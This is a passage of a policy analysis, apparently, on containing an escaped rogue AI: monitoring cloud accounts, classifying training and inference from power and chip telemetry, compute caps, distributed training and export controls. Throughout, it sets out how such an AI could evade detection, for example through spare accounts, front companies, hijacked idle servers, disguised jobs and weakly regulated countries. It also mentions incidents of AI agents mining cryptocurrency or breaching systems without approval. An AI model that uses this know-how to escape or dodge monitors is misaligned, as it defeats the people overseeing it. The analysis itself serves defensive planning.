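An AI could avoid most of this loss by preparing spare accounts in advance. If it needed an hour to start a new server and load its weights, it could run 96% of the time even with accounts that each lasted one day. But it would use up 30 accounts a month for each server it kept running. Fast suspension would therefore limit the AI much more if each new account required something scarce, such as another human helper.

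## Detecting unauthorized AI workloads

A cloud provider can suspend an account within minutes, but it first needs a reason to suspect the customer. If a rogue AI has passed the identity checks or hijacked someone else's servers, the provider has to find that reason in what the machines are doing. Signs of AI work range from the heat of a whole building to the activity of a single chip. Outsiders can observe large sites from a distance, but detecting a few chips usually requires access to the machines.

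### How much power a rogue AI would draw

A thousand H100s would draw about 1 megawatt, and a server with eight would draw about 9 kilowatts, including a share of the cooling and other equipment. These estimates are based on OpenAI's data centers, which had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that capacity to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which works out to about 1.1 kilowatts each. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a test in which an eight-H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training.

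No grid operator would notice 9 kilowatts, which is about as much as a home charger for an electric car uses. The table converts larger amounts of power into digital workers, at Epoch AI's central estimate of 15 per chip:

| Power | H100-equivalents | Digital workers | What might reveal a site this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 45,000 | 670,000 | US registers of large electricity users |
| 10 MW | 9,000 | 130,000 | Satellite images |
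| 1 MW | 900 | 13,000 | A proposed US survey of data centers |
| 500 kW | 450 | 6,700 | European reporting rules |
| 9 kW | 8 | 120 | Only data from the machine, its owner or its network |

Any threshold in megawatts will allow more AI to run undetected each year, because newer chips do more with the same power. In Artificial Analysis' benchmark, a megawatt of Nvidia's GB300 chips ran more than 20 times as many coding agents as a megawatt of H200s.

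### Satellite images and grid records

Satellite images are commercially available, and governments can photograph sites in countries that don't cooperate. The chips are indoors, so analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. They can estimate a site's power from its cooling. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates of computing power use to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

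Small sites are much harder to recognize. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. One image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings.

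Infrared images can show which data centers are in use, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Satellites would be most useful against a company or state that built a large new site to shelter a rogue AI. They wouldn't help find a rogue AI that rented servers in a known data center.

Electric utilities have records of much smaller sites. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data center draws nearly the same power day and night, but refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges do too, so steady demand alone doesn't identify one. A 100-kilowatt data center is also one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

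Governments are only beginning to collect such records in one place. In March 2026 the US energy statistics agency, the EIA (2026), launched a voluntary pilot survey, for which it had identified 196 companies. In November it proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 filers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Regulators have also approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). A European Commission regulation sets a lower threshold of 500 kilowatts of computing equipment.

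These records wouldn't show what runs in a data center, and an annual survey would be too slow to track an AI that can copy itself to another country in an afternoon.

### The rhythm of training

A faster meter at the same building can reveal whether its chips are training a model. In a large training run, all the chips calculate together and then draw less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference doesn't produce a shared cycle, because the servers keep adding new requests and dropping finished ones.

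*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software for finding this rhythm. The software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from one piece to the next. The frequency can drift, since one overheated chip slows the whole run, so it follows gradual changes and penalizes sudden jumps. If the signal is strong enough along the best path through these frequencies over time, the software reports training.

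At a 1% false alarm rate, the software detected at least 96% of training runs. A simpler test that assumed a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 59% of those with a slight drift.

The meter must take at least two readings per second, because detection fell to 33% at one per second. Ordinary utility records are much too coarse, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that training looks like any large, steady industrial load when measured hourly. Someone would therefore have to install a suitable meter at each site.

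Kimpson and colleagues tested the software only on simulated data and haven't checked their model of inference against real measurements. Other repetitive work, such as running a model through a large batch of test questions, could also trigger an alarm. In the simulations, the software still worked when the main training run used only 20% of the AI power at the site. A rogue AI using 1% of a developer's chips would be much harder to detect, especially among legitimate training runs. The method would work best at a site meant to run only inference.

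### Network traffic

A data center's operator can see how much data its servers exchange, and an internet provider can see how much leaves the building. Several servers training a trillion-parameter model together may have to exchange terabytes at every step, so the operator could notice a large run without reading the data.

Copies of a finished model need to send very little data. If an eight-chip server runs 120 workers, each writing 31 tokens per second at four bytes per token, their combined output is about 15 kilobytes per second, less than a video call uses. The workers would use more bandwidth if they browsed the web or downloaded software, but so would a legitimate customer's agents. A rogue AI's traffic is probably most noticeable while it is copying its weights to a new machine, which may take only minutes.

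### Signals from the chips

Cloud providers could roughly classify workloads using data they already collect for billing, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out. Readings from the chips allow finer distinctions.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. For each 30-second window, their software calculated features such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. It passed these features to a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees. Each tree applied a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the software combined the trees' results to classify the job as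 training or not.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. Rahman and Tajdari also left one chip model out of the classifier's training data, then tested the classifier on ordinary jobs running on that chip. Accuracy was at least 99.8%, so a provider probably wouldn't need a new classifier for every chip model.

This works because training and inference compute differently. Inference only runs data forward through the model. Training also runs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. The chip's power draw drops briefly during the update, which mostly moves data in and out of memory.

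Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured that pattern directly in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings per second for five seconds at a time. Their classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it hadn't encountered before. Unlike chip telemetry, the sensor's readings don't pass through software that a dishonest owner could alter. But inspectors would need physical access to every chip they wanted to check, and the results come from a single chip.

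| Source of the result | What it measures | What it distinguishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research cited by Ansari | Servers and their network | AI training from other work | 95% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip readings per second | Training from all other work | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cables | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy |
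| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | Training from inference | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms |

A rogue AI that knows how the monitoring works could disguise its jobs, so monitoring would probably work less well against it than in these results for ordinary work.

### Why a rogue copy looks legitimate

All these classifiers are designed to detect training, but a rogue AI can do a great deal of harm through inference alone. Suppose an employee starts an approved copy of a model to fix software, and a rogue AI starts another copy of the same model to look for security holes. Both copies read and write code using the same weights, software and chips, so their power use and telemetry would be nearly identical, and a classifier would correctly label both as inference.

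More detailed measurements wouldn't solve this. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system that can distinguish types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy by recording each small program that runs on a chip. The recording makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long, and the system still couldn't show who had permission to run the model.

That information has to come from authorization records, which list who started each job, who approved it and what it is for. A developer can check its running jobs against its internal approvals, and a cloud provider can check them against what the customer said it would do. The classifier can then help find mismatches, such as a language model running on a server that a customer rented to render films, or on a server that should be idle. It might have caught ROME's cryptocurrency mining, though probably not OpenAI's agents, whose approved test was supposed to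 run inference.

### Ten rogue jobs among a million

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when rogue jobs are rare. Suppose a cloud provider runs a million jobs a day, ten of which belong to a rogue AI. Its classifier detects 99% of rogue jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- Rogue jobs flagged = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Honest jobs flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000

About one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the provider needs more than 200 full-time investigators. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06%, it would need more than 600.

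A second test with the same accuracy would cut false alarms to about 100 a day and still catch nearly all the rogue jobs, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. A legitimate job unusual enough to fail one test may well fail the other.

Authorization records would help much more. If 99.9% of honest jobs matched a valid record and none of the rogue jobs did, the provider would have only about 1,010 unmatched jobs. Running the classifier on those would produce about ten false alarms and ten real ones, which one person could investigate in a few hours. But a rogue AI that rented servers through a front company, or worked inside an approved job, would have a valid record and pass this check.

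A provider could also set a stricter threshold and watch for longer. If the classifier flagged only 0.01% of legitimate jobs, there would be 100 false alarms a day. Even with only an independent 10% chance each day of detecting a rogue job, it would have a 96% chance of detecting it within 30 days. That might be soon enough to stop a long training run, but an AI running copies of itself could have spread to many other machines by then.

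### The cost to privacy

Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings don't include a model's weights, its training data or users' text, but finer measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's structure and weights from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from the experts that a mixture-of-experts model selected. Sensors installed to detect a rogue AI could therefore help someone steal a model. An inspector could reduce this risk by keeping the raw readings on site and sending out only the classifier's output.

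Reading what a model writes would be the most direct way to find out what it is doing, but also the most intrusive. A hospital's prompts may contain patient records, and a law firm's may contain clients' secrets. A provider could limit the intrusion by asking to read only jobs that lacked a valid record, which in the example above would be about 1,000 jobs a day instead of a million.

### Open-source intelligence

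People outside AI companies and governments could look for signs of a rogue AI in public information. In *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues proposed using open-source intelligence for this. They interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 kinds of evidence, with ratings for how feasible each is to collect and how valuable it would be.

Conversations that users publish, in which an AI deceives them or ignores their instructions, are valuable evidence and easy to collect. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has collected hundreds of incidents this way. Evidence that an AI is copying itself across servers would be very valuable, but it is hard to collect unless regulators can demand it. Investigators could start with public logs of new website certificates and records of which internet addresses point to which servers.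 These might reveal, for example, a group of new servers with the same unusual settings. Activity that continues for days without a break is weak evidence because it is easy to imitate.

Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the few companies that run frontier models for others the most reliable sign currently available. This could expose an agent that depends on one of those companies, but not a rogue AI that runs its own weights on its own servers. They argue that outsiders could monitor this traffic without special access, but acknowledge that cloud and model providers are the ones who can see it. Outsiders would probably need those companies' help.

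Bollinger and colleagues say that investigators can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence from open sources alone, and that nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed case. Public reports could still help investigators connect what different companies know. After Hugging Face announced its breach, OpenAI took four days to discover that its own models were involved. An outside group that asked every major developer to check its logs might have shortened that delay.

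## Limits on training, on inference and on large clusters

A limit on compute that applies to everyone would also apply to a rogue AI, so nobody would have to identify which computing jobs are its own. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from MIRI, distinguishes restrictions on training, on inference and on post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). Governments could also limit how many chips one site or owner may have, whatever the chips are used for.

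| Limit | Before a dangerous model exists | After its weights have escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per training run | Can prevent anyone from training the model | Doesn't stop existing copies, but can deny the AI a larger successor |
| Inference | Has little effect except to slow research done by AI | Limits the number of copies, if every owner of chips enforces it |
| Chips per site or owner | Slows very large training runs | Limits how much hardware the AI can take over at once |

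### What a training cap can stop

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train and a cap limits training runs to 10^25. Developers then can't build the model until better methods cut the requirement tenfold. If the model already exists and its weights escape, the cap has no effect on the copies, because running a model involves no training.

The cap could still keep the AI from training a larger successor, but only on machines whose owners enforce it. A rogue AI with 1,000 H100s of its own would need at least 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, so a shortage of chips would hold it back more than any law. An AI that controlled all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could in theory perform that many in eight hours. A cap would matter much more in that case, provided the AI couldn't switch off whatever enforces it.

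The limit also has to cover a model's whole training history. Otherwise a developer could train a model up to the limit, save the weights and continue in a new run. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes adding the compute used for fine-tuning, and for preparing the fine-tuning data, to the original model's total. The total for a distilled model, which is trained to imitate another model, would include the compute used to train that other model. Under this rule, a model that an escaped frontier model distilled from itself could be over the limit from the start. But inspectors who found the distilled model on a server couldn't work out its history from the weights, and a rogue AI would have no reason to keep honest records.

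### The thresholds in law

The EU and California use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, not to forbid training. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Developers of general-purpose models above it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari explains. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, also set the threshold for reporting training runs at 10^26 operations. It had a separate threshold for computing clusters with fast networking, at 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s. Ansari points out that the EU and US rules relied on compute figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent way to check them.

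The 10^26 threshold already misses some very capable models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the 2026 Claude models fell below it. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the compute Kaplan reported includes post-training. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, which would exempt most of these models.

Anthropic wants a lower threshold. It called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

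David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller developers. He put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's statement about most Claude models is consistent with that estimate. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that newer methods cut the requirement to a third. Another developer with those methods could then match Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP.

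### MIRI's proposed treaty

People who want actual caps disagree by a factor of a million about where to set them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four detailed proposals, two of which would allow training runs of up to 10^27. Here its limits on processing speed are converted into H100s:

| Proposal | Training: regulate above | Training: ban above | Hardware: regulate above | Hardware: ban above |
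|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 50 H100s | 5,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 500 H100s | 50,000 H100s |

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the strictest on training. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and approves and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* also lists a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

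MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could do enormous harm. Some near-frontier models of 2025 were trained with only a little more compute than the limit allows. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. Because better methods would make models at the limit more capable each year, the treaty would also ban research into such methods. A rogue AI would ignore that ban, but it would have fewer new methods to copy.

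Like Sastry and colleagues, MIRI argues that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control inference as well, which takes more invasive measures. They must also control inference once a model can automate much of AI research, since it could find methods that make up for missing hardware. Such a model may be close, given how much of the research at Anthropic is already done by AI.

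Under the treaty, groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents could operate only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At peak speed, they would take a year to perform 10^24 operations, so the limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. The chip limit does much less to stop a rogue AI from running copies of itself, because 16 H100s could run about 240 digital workers by Epoch AI's central estimate.

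The limit is also based on processing speed and ignores memory. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as a GB300 does, six of them total 15 H100-equivalents and could stay outside the monitored facilities. Together they have 1,728 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3.

### Why inference is harder to cap

A training run is one large job whose total compute someone can add up. Inference consists of many small jobs that don't depend on each other, so 100 distant sites running separate copies of the AI can do about as much work as one site with all the chips.

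The proposed speed limits would therefore still allow many copies to run. Aguirre's ban would start at about 50,000 H100s, enough to run 750,000 digital workers, and Miotti and colleagues' ban at 5,000 H100s, enough for 75,000. Aguirre's limit on inference applies to the speed of each cluster running a model, so an AI using many separate clusters might comply at each one. A limit low enough to stop a single copy of a frontier model would have to apply to individual servers, including those of businesses that run their own models.

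Cutting a company's total inference wouldn't necessarily cut the inference a rogue AI uses. If OpenAI had to halve its inference, it might turn away customers while hidden copies of the AI kept running.

Barnett and colleagues rate how ready each kind of control is. Training thresholds and controls on whole data centers, such as kill switches, face no technological hurdles. On-chip controls, software controls and restrictions on consumer computers get the lowest rating. Barnett and colleagues hope consumer computers can stay exempt, but say this may not be possible once advanced models have spread or dangerous work takes very little compute.

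They give a middle rating to inference-only hardware, meaning chips that can't train models efficiently. A rogue AI could run copies of itself on these chips, but it would have trouble training a successor. If inference-only chips supplied 90% of a data center's computing power, an AI that took over the whole site would have only the remaining 10% for training.

Hardware-specific models would be more useful after an escape. Their weights can't easily run without particular hardware, so an AI that copied its weights elsewhere would also need that hardware. Another idea is to build models that resist fine-tuning, so that nobody could add dangerous abilities to them. Both ideas have the lowest rating.

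### Where training and inference overlap

Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model has to write many attempts before training can strengthen the successful ones. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the model writes ten attempts of equal length and trains only on the best, the writing takes 20 of every 26 operations, or 77%.

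A rogue AI could collect training data as it worked by saving its successful attempts at ordinary tasks. Scattered servers can do this, and a workload classifier would label it inference.

Developers have made models much more capable without lowering their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. It attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. It cautions that Anthropic tested the models under differing conditions.

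Epoch AI also finds that capabilities began improving faster around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning and inference. But several things changed at once, and one of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Unlike a FLOP limit, a limit on loss doesn't become looser as training gets more efficient. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone. But Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, and warns that a limit on pretraining could push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

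Developers could also cheat by making a model's loss look worse than its abilities would suggest. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. They still support the proposal as a start. They worry more that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

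An escaped frontier model would already be pretrained. If it were the size of Kimi K3, it could fine-tune itself on about 160 billion tokens before reaching MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP.

Methods for improving a model without a conventional training run make it even harder to separate training from inference. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that computing used for search and revision while a model answers can help more than the same amount used for a larger model. A law would also have to specify whether updating a model's weights during use counts as training, and inspectors would have to detect such updates on machines meant only for inference.

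### Training over slow connections

A limit on cluster size would do less to prevent training if an AI could combine many small clusters. The largest collaborative run of this kind by March 2026 produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model. Participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and it performed about as well as models of similar scale trained in single data centers.

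Multiplying 6 FLOP by the numbers of parameters and tokens gives about 4.8×10^23 FLOP for the run. That is nearly half of MIRI's limit, but only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

Each participant used a server with eight B200s. The servers trained separately for a while, then exchanged summaries of how their weights had changed, compressed more than 146-fold. At 2 bytes per weight, a summary would be 144 gigabytes uncompressed and about 1 gigabyte compressed. A connection of 100 megabits per second can send 1 gigabyte in 80 seconds.

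Participants could join and leave freely, and an automated system rewarded those who contributed useful work. A rogue AI could use a similar design to keep training while owners reclaimed some of the servers it had hijacked, or to pay strangers for the use of their servers. But eight B200s count as about 18 H100-equivalents, so MIRI's treaty would require even one of these servers to be in a monitored facility.

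Exchanging results less often keeps chips busier but makes the trained model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. When eight workers exchanged results every 100 steps over 100-megabit connections, their chips were busy 36% of the time. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised this to 85%, but the model's perplexity, another way of expressing loss, rose from 18.65 to 28.17. A perplexity of 28 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. The paper's own method let the chips keep working during some of the exchanges, which avoids part of this trade-off.

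Google DeepMind and Google Research are also working on distributed training (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). If the Covenant method worked at a much larger scale, about 260 servers like those its participants used could reach 10^26 FLOP in a year at a third of peak speed. The Covenant run used 200 times less compute than that, so it doesn't show that the method would work at that scale.

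### Limits on chips per site and per owner

The record computing capacity of a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. An AI that takes over the largest site therefore gets more hardware each year:

| Chips at one site (H100-equivalents) | Digital workers | Shortest time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 22 million | 9 hours |
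| 100,000 | 1.5 million | 6 days |
| 10,000 | 150,000 | 8 weeks |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 19 months |

A limit of 100,000 chips per site would greatly reduce the number of copies an AI could run after taking over one site. It would do little to prevent large training runs, since 100,000 chips running at a third of peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in less than three weeks. The limit would also do little if the same administrator accounts controlled many sites.

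A limit per owner would address that problem, but it would also have to count chips by user, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Even at Google, which owns its chips, Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind uses slightly under half of them.

Governments could also restrict only the compute that companies use for research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Under this formula, cutting research compute to a tenth, with the same labor, would reduce progress to 35% of its previous pace.

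METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute Anthropic would have had reason to add, and that this strengthens the case for limiting research compute. Under such a limit, a rogue AI inside a developer would have to share the developer's smaller compute allowance or exceed it. But Barnett's study of past innovations suggests that a limit wouldn't stop discovery.

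The broadest limit would be a worldwide halt to making AI chips. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. A halt would prevent that growth, and rival governments could verify the halt by monitoring a few dozen factories. A rogue AI could still compete for existing chips, but it could no longer expand by buying new ones.

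### Weaker defenders and unused capacity

Limits on large clusters could weaken the developers best able to fight a rogue AI. With 1.74 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI would have 100 times as much compute as a rogue AI with 17,400. If a limit reduced OpenAI's compute to 100,000 H100-equivalents, its advantage would fall to less than sixfold. The loss would be smaller if other defenders got the remaining chips, although separate organizations would have to coordinate their work.

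Limits can also leave an "overhang," or unused capacity that allows a sudden jump later. Larsen and colleagues note that if companies keep finding better training methods but can't use them in large runs, the methods build up. Someone could steal them, or a company could break the limit and quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. Moving chips from research to other work leaves an overhang of compute, because a company can move the chips back.

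Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained. People could also lift the limit gradually, or never, but a rogue AI wouldn't wait for them to lift it. MIRI's treaty would limit a training run to 10^24 operations, which OpenAI's chips could perform in about five minutes at peak speed. Communication between chips would make a real run much slower, but the hardware for a run far over the limit would already be in place.

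MIRI considers a similar objection in its proposal, about a country that breaks the treaty. If the coalition had dismantled AI chips and the factories that make them, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI would instead keep the chips so people could continue using existing AI, and rely on inspections and enforcement to prevent a sudden jump. A developer could reduce the danger by disconnecting unused chips, but would then need time to reconnect them for defense.

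## Countries and data centers outside the controls

Limits on training runs or clusters hinder a rogue AI only where a government enforces them. An AI that loses its servers in one country can look for others abroad, so countries that don't apply a control make it less effective.

### Where the chips are

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States has 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 and China has about 10%. The 18% in other countries would be about 3.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or twice OpenAI's estimated fleet.

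The American share of AI compute is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States got 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models, and its share of computing power is 10%. Epoch AI put that share at 15% in May 2025, but the drop may not be real, because the older figure covers GPU clusters and the newer one comes from customs and production data.

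People can use chips located in another country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large clusters are accessible remotely through cloud services. The United States could also regulate many data centers abroad through their American owners.

As data center construction spreads, limiting compute will depend on more governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the American lead as fragile, because grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit construction in the United States while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects China to own about 15% of global compute by 2031, Europe 5%, and all other countries except the United States 11%. Large projects already announced in that last group total almost 24 gigawatts. Even at the 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent of OpenAI's 2025 data centers, that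 is enough power for about 22 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

### Which rules apply where

Most of the rules in force in December 2026 are American export rules, which apply abroad because the chips depend on American technology. The United States has required licenses for exports to a wider group of countries since 2023, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as Heim explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

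| Place | Main rules on AI chips and data centers |
|---|---|
| United States | No general duty to verify cloud customers' identities; a voluntary energy survey |
| China | US license needed to ship advanced chips there |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | US license needed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | US license needed since November 2026, unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in the United States |
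| European Union | Developers report serious incidents with the largest models; data centers above 500 kilowatts report energy use |
| Most other countries | US license needed only for data centers that provide a lot of compute to companies from China, Macau or arms-embargoed countries |

Some countries also have rules of their own. In July 2025, for example, Malaysia began requiring a permit to re-export advanced American AI chips.

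Nearly all the licensing rules concern where chips go and which companies use them. They don't require anyone to check whether the software on a chip is authorized. The largest gap in customer checks is in the United States, because it has most of the chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The main attempt to cover the whole world was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips freely, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Each remaining country could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, and companies that met security and reporting standards could get permission for more.

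The rule was designed to control where large AI clusters were built, so it did little to restrict small ones. A buyer in the middle group could get about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Epoch AI's central estimate is that those could run about 25,000 digital workers.

The rule never took effect in practice. Morrison Foerster recounts that in May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration formally repealed it only in November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access to chips, so for 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied. The repeal also removed a control on exporting certain model weights.

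The replacement covers much less of the world. It restores the earlier license requirements and extends them to the five countries in the table, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers chip diversion unusually likely. The exemption for American buyers requires exporters to file reports, but a rogue AI's front company might qualify if it had a convincing American headquarters.

### If 95% of the world's chips were covered

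If governments brought 95% of the 20 million H100-equivalents under effective controls, the remaining one million would be enough to run 15 million digital workers. A rogue AI couldn't use all of that compute, because most of it would already have owners and paying customers.

A rough calculation, with invented but plausible shares, gives a sense of how many it could use unnoticed:

- **Renting:** A tenth of the million chips are for rent, and the AI rents a tenth of those. It gets 10,000 chips, at a cost of about $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour.
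- **Hijacking:** The AI breaks into servers that hold 5% of the remaining 900,000 chips. To avoid attention, it runs only when they are idle, a tenth of the time. It gets the equivalent of 4,500 chips.

The total is 14,500 H100-equivalents, or about 1.5% of the uncovered chips. That much compute could run more than 200,000 digital workers, enough to do serious harm. But it is less than 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, too little for the AI to improve quickly through its own research alone.

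The result depends on how the uncovered chips are distributed. If they were in ten sites of 100,000 chips each, satellites could find every site, and the obstacle would be getting the host governments to act. If they were in 125,000 eight-chip servers, investigators would struggle to find them, but the AI would also have trouble using them together to train a large successor.

Coverage would also have to keep improving as the world's supply of compute grows. If the total reaches 50 million H100-equivalents, 95% coverage would leave out 2.5 million, and governments would need to cover 98% to keep the uncovered amount at one million. Mistakes in the covered countries matter just as much. If controls failed for 5% of the 19 million covered chips, the AI could reach another 950,000.

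### Why a government might not act

Some governments would be willing but unable to enforce controls. A country with a few new data centers may have no inspectors who can tell what the servers are doing, and smugglers have already exploited weak checks in several countries. Other governments could provide training and equipment. If an American company owns the data center, its head office could apply the same checks abroad as at home.

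Other governments could enforce controls but might choose not to. Countries compete for data centers, and a country with few checks is cheaper and more convenient for customers. Cloud companies have used this argument against strict rules in the United States, warning that foreign customers would leave. Each country is therefore reluctant to go first, although all of them might accept a rule that applied to everyone.

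A state might also protect a rogue AI for military or economic advantage, or because the AI has deceived its officials. This could give the AI far more hardware than it could get by hiding. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, in northern China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 105,000 H100-equivalents, seven times as many as in the calculation above. China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in total, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. There is no sign that China or any other state plans to shelter such a system, and a government that sheltered one would also endanger itself.

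### A worldwide regime

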